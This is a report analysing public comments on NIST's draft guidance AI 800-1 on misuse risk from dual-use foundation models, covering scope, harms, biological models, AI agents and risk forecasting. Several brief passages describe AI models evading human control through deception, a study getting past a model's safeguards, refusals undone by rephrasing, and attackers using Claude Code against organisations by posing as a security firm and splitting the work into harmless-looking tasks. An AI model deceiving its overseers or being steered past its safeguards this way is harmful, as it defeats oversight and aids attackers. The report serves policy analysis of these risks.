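# Public comments on NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1)

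## The draft guidance and how the public commented on it

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is draft U.S. government guidance for organizations that build powerful general-purpose AI models. It concerns misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use such a model to cause harm, for example by developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the draft, is a Department of Commerce agency that normally works on measurement and technical standards. A new office inside NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute ("the Institute"), wrote the draft. The Biden administration had announced the Institute in November 2023, and according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this was its first guidance document.

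The assignment came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In section 4.1(a)(ii), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for red-teaming (testing in which people try to misuse a model or defeat its safeguards), including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety and security of "dual-use foundation models".

The U.S. AI Safety Institute interpreted that assignment broadly. Its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), lists 21 practices, of which only Practice 4.2 is mainly about red teams. The others cover planning, security, release decisions, monitoring and disclosure. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, objected that Biden's order had required a paper but not the draft's tone or content.

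The guidance is not binding, and NIST cannot fine a developer who ignores it. The Institute offered its practices as examples, noting that a given practice may not suit every context, that other practices may work as well, and that people will invent new ones. In the second draft, the Institute added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence and a statement that organizations could meet the objectives in a manner they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks. Companies still had reason to care about the wording, because customers, courts and legislators can treat a federal account of good practice as the measure of reasonable care.

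### Which models the guidance concerns

The Institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of raw text or images instead of learning from examples that people have labeled. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

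The definition comes with three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses in many kinds of target; and evading human control or oversight through deception. "Dual-use" is an older term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. Here it means that the same abilities that help a chemist or a network's defenders may also help an attacker.

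A model with dangerous abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. The Institute acknowledged that people can also misuse many smaller, specialized models, including some image generators, but the size floor excludes them. The Institute also left out accidents, bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements), for which it pointed developers to other guidance. Commenters disagreed about whether this was the right scope.

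### Seven objectives and what lies beneath them

The first draft has seven objectives, roughly in the order in which a developer would come to them.

1. *Anticipate potential misuse risk.* Before building a model, the developer writes threat profiles (who might misuse the model, for what task and with what harm) and forecasts the model's abilities from those of similar existing models.
2. *Establish plans for managing misuse risk.* The developer decides what level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable and draws up a roadmap for staying below it.
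3. *Manage the risks of model theft.* The developer works out who might steal the model, and holds off building a more capable one until its security is good enough.
4. *Measure misuse risk.* The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and sets red teams to work on its safeguards.
5. *Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models.* The developer considers how each form of release would change the risk, adds safeguards in proportion, and goes ahead only if the risk falls within its own tolerance.
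6. *Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.* The developer watches for misuse, responds to incidents, and protects the employees and outside researchers who report problems.
7. *Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.* The developer publishes regular reports on its models' risks and safeguards, opens its risk management to independent scrutiny, and sends verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

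The Institute calls an objective "an aspirational outcome". Under each objective, the draft lists practices, recommendations and documentation. Practices are suggested ways of reaching the objective, and recommendations are details that often affect whether a practice works. Documentation is what the developer could show the public, or selected outsiders, as evidence of what it did.

Objective 6, for example, has five practices, including Practice 6.2, "Maintain a process to respond to incidents of model misuse." This practice has four recommendations, including that the developer decide in advance who is responsible for responding and consider holding drills for urgent cases. The documentation for the practice is a summary of the response process and who does what in it. Recommendations are numbered by objective, practice and recommendation, so the one about drills is 6.2.4.

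The suggested documentation gives the voluntary scheme a little force. Developers may use a different practice, but the Institute suggested that they document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well. This is similar to what corporate lawyers call "comply or explain", except that there is no penalty for doing neither.

Before stating its objectives, the Institute listed seven difficulties and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do much of this well. Among them, an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm. A high test score is also weak evidence of real-world harm if the attacker needs a laboratory or a way to spread what the laboratory makes. Methods for judging safeguards were immature, and the few experts who can judge a weapons risk may have to keep what they know to themselves. Writing for the Software & Information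 Industry Association (SIIA), Abbate and Lekas praised the clarity of this list and used it to argue that the Institute should label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance exists for it.

### Two rounds of comments

NIST released the first draft on July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST released it alongside a free software package for testing AI systems against attack and the final versions of three other documents. The Federal Register published the formal invitation to comment, *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), on August 8, and the comment period closed on September 9.

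The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared on January 15, 2025. In the accompanying announcement, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency said that "more than 70" experts from industry, academia and civil society had sent feedback on the first. It listed five changes:

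- a new appendix on existing ways of measuring misuse risk;
- two more appendices that apply the guidance to particular dangers, one to chemical and biological misuse (sixteen pages on its own) and one to cyberattacks;
- more stress on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible;
- revisions to make the guidance useful, and proportionate, for developers of open models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download;
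- new material for other actors in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, although the initial developers who first build a model remained the main audience.

The Institute kept the seven objectives in the same order and reworded every title. For example, "Manage the risks of model theft" became "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)".

The second comment round ran until March 15, 2025. On January 20, five days after the draft's release, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. In a further order on January 23, he told officials to immediately review all actions that agencies had taken under the rescinded order (Federal Register, 2025). NIST kept the comment period open. The Institute had also cited a 2020 statute and a national security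 memorandum as grounds for its work, so the second draft did not rest on the executive order alone. But people who commented in March had no assurance that anyone would finish the document.

### Who commented

Many of the easily found submissions are on the commenters' own websites, and these come mostly from think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. In the first round, SIIA and NetChoice commented on behalf of technology companies. Two think tanks, TechFreedom (2024) and the Center for Data Innovation, also commented, the latter in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Of the groups that work on the risks of advanced AI, IAPS submitted its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* in the first round, and the Center for AI Policy submitted its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025)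 in the second.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) commented in both rounds. The second draft also drew comments from two organizations with specialist knowledge, the Institute for Security and Technology (*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025) and EBRC (*Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document*, 2025).

| Commenter | Who it is | Round | Main request or point |
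|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Trade association of software and information companies | First | Match the practices to what developers can now measure; allow for differences between models |
| NetChoice | Trade association of internet companies | First | Drop the pessimistic tone; give AI's benefits their due |
| TechFreedom | Technology policy think tank | First | Pointed to the "marginal risk and benefit" analysis that NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, recommends |
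| ITIF | Parent of the Center for Data Innovation, a data policy think tank | First | Separate predictable risks from those that depend on context; cover systems of many AI agents; add incident reporting |
| IAPS | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank | First | Reorder the objectives to follow a model's life, from before training to after an incident |
| Center for AI Policy | Advocacy group for AI safety legislation | Both | Five further changes to the second draft, starting with risk thresholds (limits on the probability and severity of harm) |
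| Center for Democracy & Technology | Digital rights nonprofit | Both | Noted that the guidance does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Think tank on technology and national security | Second | Draw on its reports about malicious use, openness and failures of compliance |
| EBRC | Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a scientific body | Second | Work with scientists on the risks of specialized chemical and biological design tools |

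*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a comment on the first draft that Schuett, Williams and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024), the liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2024) and SIIA all submitted comments on the last day of the first round. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for binding AI rules, also commented. According to the aggregator PulseAugur, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked for fuller guidance on robust safeguards and on capability elicitation (getting a model to show in a test the most it can do).

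Commenters who wanted changes often began by thanking the Institute. The Princeton researchers commended it for its framework, as did the Center for Data Innovation before listing four improvements, but NetChoice's comments were much sharper.

These sources can't show how opinion on the draft was divided overall, because NIST did not break down its 70 experts by sector or opinion, and the comments that organizations chose to publish are not a random sample of those sent. NIST promised in the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) to post all relevant second-round comments on regulations.gov under docket NIST-2025-0001. For a related document on generative AI, NIST posted a list of who had commented and when. It does not appear to have published such a list for the first round on AI 800-1, or to have answered the comments point by point.

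It is hard to trace a change in the second draft to any one comment on the first. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, wrote afterwards that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. It may be right, but other commenters could say something similar. IAPS had asked for objectives that follow a model's life cycle, and the Center for AI Policy welcomed the second draft's greater detail on life-cycle timelines as consistent with its own earlier feedback. The Institute kept the old order and added a diagram that places the seven objectives around the life cycle, a change neither group can claim alone. SIIA, which had wanted particular practices labeled "aspirational", also got something close to its request. The Institute did not apply the label, but it conceded in a footnote to the second draft that the state of the science may put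 some objectives out of full reach, in which case the practices serve mainly to bring a developer closer to them.

The comments were also not the only influence on the text. On October 24, 2024, between the two drafts, Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the Institute to produce guidance on testing AI models and managing their risks. The second draft cites this memorandum, and the appendices on weapons and cyberattacks may owe as much to the memorandum as to any comment. A match between a request and a change is therefore weak evidence that the request caused the change unless NIST linked the two, and NIST linked changes to comments only in general terms.

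### The guidance in December 2026

No final version of AI 800-1 seems to have followed the second draft, whose announcement NIST last updated on February 4, 2025. The Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, after Trump ordered the government to rename AI "super intelligence", the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not mention AI 800-1. The center has turned to narrower drafts on testing, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* on November 24, 2026, which is open for comment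 until February 22, 2027.

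## Which harms and which models the guidance should cover

Section 2 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft limits the guidance to harms that someone causes on purpose and to models that meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Some commenters wanted the guidance to cover more harms or more kinds of model, and others wanted the Institute to define the scope more precisely.

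### The harms in each draft

In Section 2 the Institute divided misuse into emerging risks, such as a model helping someone develop a novel biological weapon, and harms that were already happening, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them). The list in Section 1 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and "deception and obfuscation". The Institute named bias, discrimination and hallucination among the excluded harms in the body of Section 2, but put accidents in an endnote.

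The first draft refers to two kinds of deception, but none of its practices deals with either by name. The executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers a model that escapes human control by deceiving people, while Section 1 refers to a person who uses a model to deceive someone else. Practice 1.1.2, which lists known misuse risks for developers to consider, includes weapons, cyberattacks and sexual imagery but not deception. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute removed deception from the opening list but kept it in the definition. A model that is good at evading oversight can therefore still count as a dual-use foundation model, although the guidance has no advice about the evasion.

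The Institute also rewrote its opening paragraph to refer to harm "to public safety or national security", where the first draft had only "harm". The change is smaller than it looks, because both drafts use "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety, and the Institute had already used the phrase when introducing its objectives in the first draft.

| Harm | Main places in the first draft | Main places in the second draft |
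|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Sections 1 and 2, Practice 1.1 | Sections 1 and 2, Practice 1.2, Appendix D (chemical and biological only) |
| Cyberattacks | Section 1, Practice 1.1 | Section 1, Practice 1.2, Appendix E |
| Deception | Section 1, definition | Definition |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery | Sections 1 and 2, Practice 1.1, Appendix B | Sections 1 and 2, Appendix B |
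| Bias, discrimination, hallucination | Ruled out by name in Section 2 | Not named in Section 2 |
| Accidents | Ruled out in endnote 6 | Ruled out in footnote vii, but raised once in Appendix D |

### Sexual imagery and the size floor

The definition of a dual-use foundation model fits concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, which are mostly about large, general models, but it fits sexual imagery poorly because image generators can be small. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022 for anyone to download, had about one billion parameters, far fewer than the "tens of billions" in the definition.

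A developer who followed the first draft would have planned for sexual imagery under Practice 1.1.2, even though the guidance did not cover many of the models that produce it. The Institute partly acknowledged this problem by mentioning small image generators in endnote 6 of that draft.

One proposal would have widened this gap. Schuett and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested that NIST name some systems that fall outside the definition, to give developers more certainty. Their example was image-only models, which they thought NIST could describe as not "applicable across a wide range of contexts". This would give developers more certainty, but it would exclude even a very large image generator, so the guidance would cover sexual imagery only from general models that produce both images and text.

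The mismatch is less visible in the second draft, but it remains. The list of example risks for threat profiles, now in Practice 1.2.2, includes weapons and automated cyberattacks but no longer includes sexual imagery. Developers may still write a threat profile for it, since the list only gives examples. Footnote vii repeats the point about smaller models without the reference to image generators. The Institute kept sexual imagery in Sections 1 and 2, and Appendix B still suggests that developers filter known images of this kind out of their training data. But the two new appendices on particular dangers run to 28 pages, and neither is about sexual imagery, which the Institute had called a current harm. This may be because NIST covered such imagery in a separate report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024).

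Congress has since addressed the problem with a law that applies regardless of a model's size. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Act covers publishers and platforms but sets no requirements for developers of image generators before release, the stage AI 800-1 mainly covers.

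### Bias, discrimination and accidents

The broadest request to add harms came from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society, which studies the social effects of data and automation. In a joint comment on the first draft, they wrote that leaving out misuse connected with bias, discrimination and hallucination "would be a significant failure".

The first was that people can use a model to discriminate on purpose. The two groups cited an experiment in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2023), in which researchers got past a model's safeguards by interfering with how it chooses its next word. The model then responded to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. The commenters also cited Russia's use of social media to inflame social divisions before the 2016 U.S. election, and expected malicious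 actors to use foundation models similarly.

Their second argument was that developers can't manage the harms on the Institute's list without considering discrimination. Non-consensual intimate imagery mostly harms women and LGBTQ+ people, and they cited one estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were such depictions. Different kinds of phishing work on different age groups. Safeguards can also fail some groups more than others. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people disproportionately, and a detector for intimate imagery with the same flaw would protect them less well.

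The first argument is hard for the Institute to answer, because its definition of misuse requires only that someone cause harm on purpose, and a person who uses a model to harass a minority does that. The Institute included fake intimate images, though a single one seldom threatens public safety, so it can't easily exclude harassment for that reason. Hallucination is a weaker case, since a propagandist who wants false text can ask the model for it. The second argument supports a smaller change than the two groups wanted. It is a good reason to consult people who know the victims and to check that safeguards work for everyone, but developers could do both without treating bias as a separate harm.

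The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asked the Institute to cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse, or else to state the limit in the title and text and write a second document. The center complained that the exclusion was "buried in footnote 6". Its main concern was biology, where a user with no bad intentions might still produce something harmful. A developer might also do so if a red team got an alarming result from a biological model and the developer tried to confirm it in a laboratory, since a careless experiment could create the hazard. The center thought the guidance might lead to more such experiments. It added that Biden's order had not restricted the guidelines to deliberate misuse.

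The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also raised the risks of accidents and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stanford researchers raised risks other than misuse too. The definition partly supports the point about misalignment, because a model can escape human control without a malicious user.

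The Institute still excluded accidents from the guidance's scope in the second draft, and it moved the sentence saying so from the back of the document to the foot of the page on scope, where readers are more likely to see it. But in section D.1.1 of the new appendix on chemistry and biology, the Institute suggests that organizations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise.

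In the second round the Center for Democracy & Technology, this time writing alone, called the new draft "a marked improvement". It accepted that one document could not practically cover every type of risk, and thanked the Institute for making the limits of the guidance more explicit. The thanks are slightly odd, because Section 2 no longer names bias, discrimination or hallucination and says only that the guidance does not address "all important risks". The center's position on this dispute had changed much more than the text had. The center still asked that developers not take an exclusion as permission to neglect a risk, and noted that many of the practices, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, help with other risks anyway.

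### How many models meet the definition

The definition's criteria for size and training method are easy to apply. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters. The last part of the definition, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk", is harder to apply. Schuett and colleagues thought that few of the 180 models, if any, posed a serious risk, but they expected others to disagree and some companies to be overly cautious. The guidance therefore applied to almost no existing models or to at least 180, depending on how a reader interprets the last part.

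Schuett and colleagues asked for clear examples of models that the guidance would and would not cover, rather than a precise definition. They argued that nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous and that the wording should leave room for that. A model would probably be covered if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, or if it passed certain scores, still to be set by NIST, on tests of dangerous abilities. Biden had used the 10^26 figure in his executive order to decide which companies must report to the government. Schuett and colleagues would also have used it to decide which developers should follow the most demanding practices, with lighter versions for everyone else.

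Such a marker is useful because a developer can calculate it from its training plans, before there is any model to test. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out in their comment that attackers can get more out of an existing model by giving it tools for a particular task or by letting it compute for longer when it runs, and that the gain might equal that from a new generation of models. Neither method increases the amount of computation used in training, so that amount may become an even rougher guide.

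The Institute did not adopt the marker or add any other clear cases, so developers still have to judge whether their own models meet the definition. It kept the definition and headed the glossary entry "for the purposes of these guidelines only". It also added to Section 2 that managing other risks "may be consistent with relevant aspects of these guidelines". This meets a small part of another GovAI request, that the Institute say the guidance, or parts of it, might suit some models outside the definition.

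### Biological models and Appendix D

Schuett and colleagues were thinking mainly of biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins and other biological material. They doubted that these tools were foundation models as the order defines them, and wanted NIST to extend the guidance to cover them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought some were already foundation models. It preferred the wider term "biological AI models", because a model that predicts how a disease will spread, for example, can be dangerous without designing anything.

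The center checked ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, against each clause of the definition. ESM3 learned from 2.78 billion proteins, more than a third of the estimated 7.5 billion unique sequences available to the public. It was trained by self-supervision, filling in parts that its developers had hidden. The largest version has 98 billion parameters. Its developers offered it for uses from medicine to clean energy, which the center considered a wide range of contexts.

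The center had more difficulty showing that the model met the last clause, on serious risk. Its evidence was that the developers had removed data on viruses and toxins before publishing the smallest version, which suggested that they saw some danger. But careful developers might do this without knowing whether the danger was real, and the center acknowledged that no public studies had tested whether such models increase the risk of misuse. It named one other model that it thought met the definition, the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM-100B.

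The disagreement is about what counts as breadth. A protein model can't write an essay or a computer program, but it can do many different tasks within biology, which the center compared to the many tasks a chatbot can do within language. How breadth is defined affects many models. When Schuett and colleagues excluded narrowly applicable models, including those trained only on biological sequences, their count fell from 180 to about 120.

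The 10^26 marker would not have settled which models the guidance should cover, because biological models take far less computation to train. Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. EvolutionaryScale said that training its model ESM3 took a little over 10^24 operations, well above the biological threshold and about a hundredth of the general one.

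If the guidance covered biological models, the center wanted them to have their own section, since several practices assume a chatbot. An expert can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but often can't tell from a protein sequence alone. A harmless-looking output may also become harmful after another tool processes it, so the center wanted developers to consider models in combination. Red teams usually check whether a chatbot gives novices information that experts already have, but a red team working with a biological model may discover something dangerous that nobody knew. The center therefore recommended tight security for such tests and rules about what to publish. It also wanted developers to test with harmless stand-ins and follow the federal policy on hazardous pathogen research. Because no developer can test for every biological danger, it wanted them to prioritize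 those that could start a pandemic.

Appendix D of the second draft matches several of these requests, but for general models. There the Institute recommends using harmless stand-ins and complying with the federal rules, and gives particular weight to agents that can spread from person to person. It divides potential attackers into states and three kinds of non-state actor, from an organized group to a lone person with little expertise. Developers can then ask which obstacles a model would remove for each. The obstacles may be technical or practical, such as getting equipment. The Institute also counts motivation, reasoning that people put off by a task's difficulty may attempt it if it looks manageable.

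In the appendix, the Institute also suggests deciding how much to restrict an ability by weighing its legitimate uses against its harmful ones. For abilities with many legitimate uses, such as summarizing the scientific literature, it suggests basic identity checks and monitoring. Where the uses are valuable but the potential harm is serious, a developer might also ask for proof that the user belongs to an institution. Abilities with almost no legitimate use call for severe restriction. The Institute also advises that a developer can usually publish its general method and the background of its experts, but should think carefully before publishing detailed scenarios or its estimates for them. It expects government agencies to supply much of what developers lack, especially knowledge of who the attackers are.

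In a footnote, the Institute still excludes specialized biological models from the appendix's scope. Section D.2.1 describes them as "important potential sources of risk" that usually need other kinds of measurement. The Institute does ask developers to consider whether a general model can operate them or help a person use them, which covers part of the center's concern about combinations. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium raised specialized design tools again in the second round, so the Institute had not settled the issue for the scientists who work most closely on it.

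### AI agents and Appendix E

An AI agent is a system built around a model. It can pursue a goal with little human direction by taking a series of actions, such as running programs or browsing the web. None of the first draft's practices mentions agents, although the Institute told developers in Practice 4.1.6 to consider what an attacker could achieve by connecting a model to other tools.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy thought this missed the most likely dangers. The researchers argued that a model that writes about hacking is very different from a system that finds a weakness, exploits it and adapts when the defenders respond. They asked NIST to include offensive agents in risk assessment and safety testing, with scenarios for cybersecurity, influence operations and autonomous weapons. They thought outsiders were in the best position to evaluate agents,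 so they also wanted developers to release standard test environments for outsiders to use.

Schuett and colleagues were more concerned with monitoring after release. They suggested that developers monitor the effects of an agent's actions as well as its written output, because the actions may cause harm even when the output looks harmless, and because the record of any single agent may show nothing wrong when agents interact. Schuett and colleagues also suggested that developers find ways for agents to identify themselves to the people and software they interact with. The Center for Data Innovation likewise asked the Institute to address systems made up of many agents.

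The Institute responds mostly in Appendix E of the second draft, which covers cyberattacks. It advises developers to consider whether an agent could carry out several or all stages of an attack, and to test models with the kinds of tools and supporting software a real attacker would use. It sorts the ways a model could make attacks worse into three categories. *Automation* lets an attacker do more with the same resources, *attainment* raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and *accessibility* lets more people carry out attacks.

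The appendix gives an example in which a model completely automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each operation then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds a quarter to the harm that such attacks already cause. The Institute warned that real cases will be less simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into than the earlier ones, which would lower the figure, or quicker attacks may attract new attackers, which would raise it. For rare disasters, it recommends multiplying the size of the harm by the increase in its likelihood.

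Much of the rest concerns how hard it is to tell attackers from defenders. A person looking for flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them, and the request is worded the same either way. The Institute therefore trusts a combination of measures, such as monitoring an account's behavior over time, more than refusals alone. It also suggests giving verified defenders a new model before everyone else, which matches a Princeton recommendation. It cautions that many organizations are slow to install patches and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

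The cybersecurity appendix meets part of the Princeton request, but influence operations and autonomous weapons, which the request also covered, have no appendix. Practice 6.1, on monitoring, still does not mention agents, and neither draft includes advice on what to do when many agents interact.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The Institute had described both tactics in Appendix E ten months earlier.

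## Whether developers can anticipate misuse before building a model

Under Objective 1, a developer forecasts who might misuse a particular model, and with what results, before building it. This is harder than describing attackers' tactics in general terms, as the Institute did in Appendix E. Several commenters doubted that anyone could make such forecasts reliably, but they drew opposite conclusions.

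### Objective 1 in the first draft

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute divided Objective 1, "Anticipate potential misuse risk", into three practices.

Under Practice 1.1, the developer keeps a list of threat profiles, each naming a dangerous ability, who might exploit it, and the task they would use it for. One profile would be a criminal gang using a model's programming skill to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The Institute suggested asking outside experts to look for gaps in the list, perhaps by letting them experiment freely with the model. They can't experiment with a model that doesn't exist yet, so the list will stay unfinished until after training has begun.

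Under Practice 1.2, the developer assumes that the misuse succeeds and estimates the damage. The estimate covers how much cheaper, larger or more effective the attack would be than one carried out with other tools, and how often people would attempt it. The developer should also consider defenses that work no matter how easy the model makes the attack, such as controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

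Under Practice 1.3, the developer estimates a planned model's dangerous abilities by comparing its characteristics with those of similar models already measured for such abilities. The developer then judges how reliable the estimate is. The Institute suggested that if the estimate is uncertain and the danger could be serious, the developer should rely on it less and test the model at intervals during development.

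The guidance puts its practices in a slightly odd order. A developer who follows the numbering lists threat profiles, each of which names a dangerous ability, two practices before estimating the model's abilities. The developer could go back and revise the list, since the Institute called risk management "an iterative process".

### The seven challenges

Of the seven challenges that the Institute listed in Section 3 of the first draft, six make Objective 1 harder to achieve.

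| Challenge in the first draft | Difficulty for Objective 1 | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models are broadly applicable | People will use the model in fields its developer never considered, so the list of threats will have gaps | Adds that others may build the model into systems its developer did not consider |
| 2. Capabilities do not clearly translate across domains | A similar model's score on one task is weak evidence about another | Now concerns results that may not hold in real situations |
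| 3. It is difficult to predict how scale affects performance | The planned amount of data and computation gives only a rough forecast | Broader: the abilities that matter for misuse are themselves hard to predict |
| 4. The link between a measured capability and harm is often unclear | A correct forecast of ability can still leave the damage unknown | Stresses that harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some |
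| 5. Methods to evaluate safeguards are nascent | Little; this matters mainly for later objectives | Adds that safeguards are often brittle |
| 6. Evaluating risk may depend on scarce expertise | The developer may have nobody who can write or check a weapons profile | Almost unchanged |
| 7. It is difficult to emulate attackers | The developer may underestimate an attacker's time, equipment or skill | Almost unchanged |

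The third challenge is the most awkward for the Institute because Practice 1.3 depends on comparing models' characteristics, and size and computation are the ones a developer knows best before building a model.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society (2024) complained that the Institute had written the objectives as if these uncertainties "don't exist or are easily resolvable". This criticism is fair to Practice 1.2, which gives no advice on uncertainty, but too harsh on Practice 1.3, where two of the four recommendations are about it. The two groups also pointed out that the Institute's list of challenges included the immaturity of methods for evaluating safeguards but not of methods for building them. The new wording about brittle safeguards matches this point. The Institute's example is a model that declines a harmful request and then complies when the user rephrases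 it.

### Research first, or caution first

The AI Alliance accepted the seven challenges but argued that the Institute had admitted many solutions did not exist and then written recommendations that assumed they did. The Alliance noted that a model learns from data, so developers cannot read program code to see how it will respond. It also complained that the Institute wanted developers to measure threat profiles without explaining how to create or prioritize them. It wanted the Institute to recommend areas for research and investment instead.

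SIIA (2024) said work on measuring misuse was in its infancy. It wanted practices to match what is technically feasible, so it asked for the "aspirational" label. It also worried that legislators might require developers to follow practices that nobody knew how to carry out, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state building NIST guidance into its statutes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) agreed that the measurements were weak and thought many of them might be too uncertain to guide decisions, now and for the foreseeable future. But it warned NIST not to assume "that uncertainty makes things safer". NIST had observed that a cheap test may suggest a danger that better tests fail to confirm, and MIRI replied that a cheap test can also miss a real danger. A model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may exploit another, especially if the attacker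 pastes the relevant documentation into the prompt. MIRI concluded that the uncertainty might be reason enough not to release powerful models widely.

The argument that research should come first is strongest for the numbers in Practice 1.2. Nobody has a tested method for estimating how often terrorists will try to use a model that does not exist, and a developer legally required to produce a figure would probably produce a bad one. The argument is weaker for the rest of Objective 1. Writing a threat profile requires knowledge of attackers more than new science, and the Alliance itself conceded later in the same comment that developers of open models "can and should identify the most significant" risks. Also, if developers wait for a proven forecasting method before they predict anything, researchers will have few predictions to check.

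Like the Alliance, Schuett and colleagues said there were no best practices for estimating risk, but they concluded that the Institute should therefore offer more guidance, in the form of suggestions. For instance, it could suggest whether to express estimates in words or numbers, who should make them, and how to combine estimates from several people.

MIRI's argument holds when the developer expects its model to be safe, a condition that MIRI did not state. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at 80 points on some test, a developer expects its planned model to score 50, and its forecasting errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those errors is 10 points, the model has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching 80. If it is 30 points, the chance is about 1 in 6. But if the developer expects a score of 90, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance that the model is dangerous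 from 84% to 63%. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for extra caution in the first case but not the second. The condition will often hold in practice, because developers most want to release a model when they expect it to be safe.

MIRI's argument is less helpful for deciding how much caution is enough. If the uncertainty lasts for the foreseeable future, a developer that waits for it to be resolved may never release a powerful model widely, however much good the model would do. The argument is most persuasive for harms as large as a pandemic, where one mistake could do more harm than many delays, and much less persuasive for harms like somewhat better phishing emails.

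The two sides were closer on the wording of the guidance than on what developers should do. Like SIIA, MIRI thought the language too optimistic, and it asked the Institute to acknowledge where a practice was "not yet feasible or reliable". SIIA's label would have done roughly that. But until the science improved, SIIA would have expected less of developers, whereas MIRI would have had them limit what they released.

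The Institute then made a change that neither had requested. Its second draft describes an objective as "a target outcome", which sounds firmer than the earlier "aspirational" outcome. In footnote viii, the Institute conceded that some objectives may be out of reach but did not say which ones. A legislator who copied the practices into a bill could easily leave out the footnote.

### Predictable and context-dependent risks

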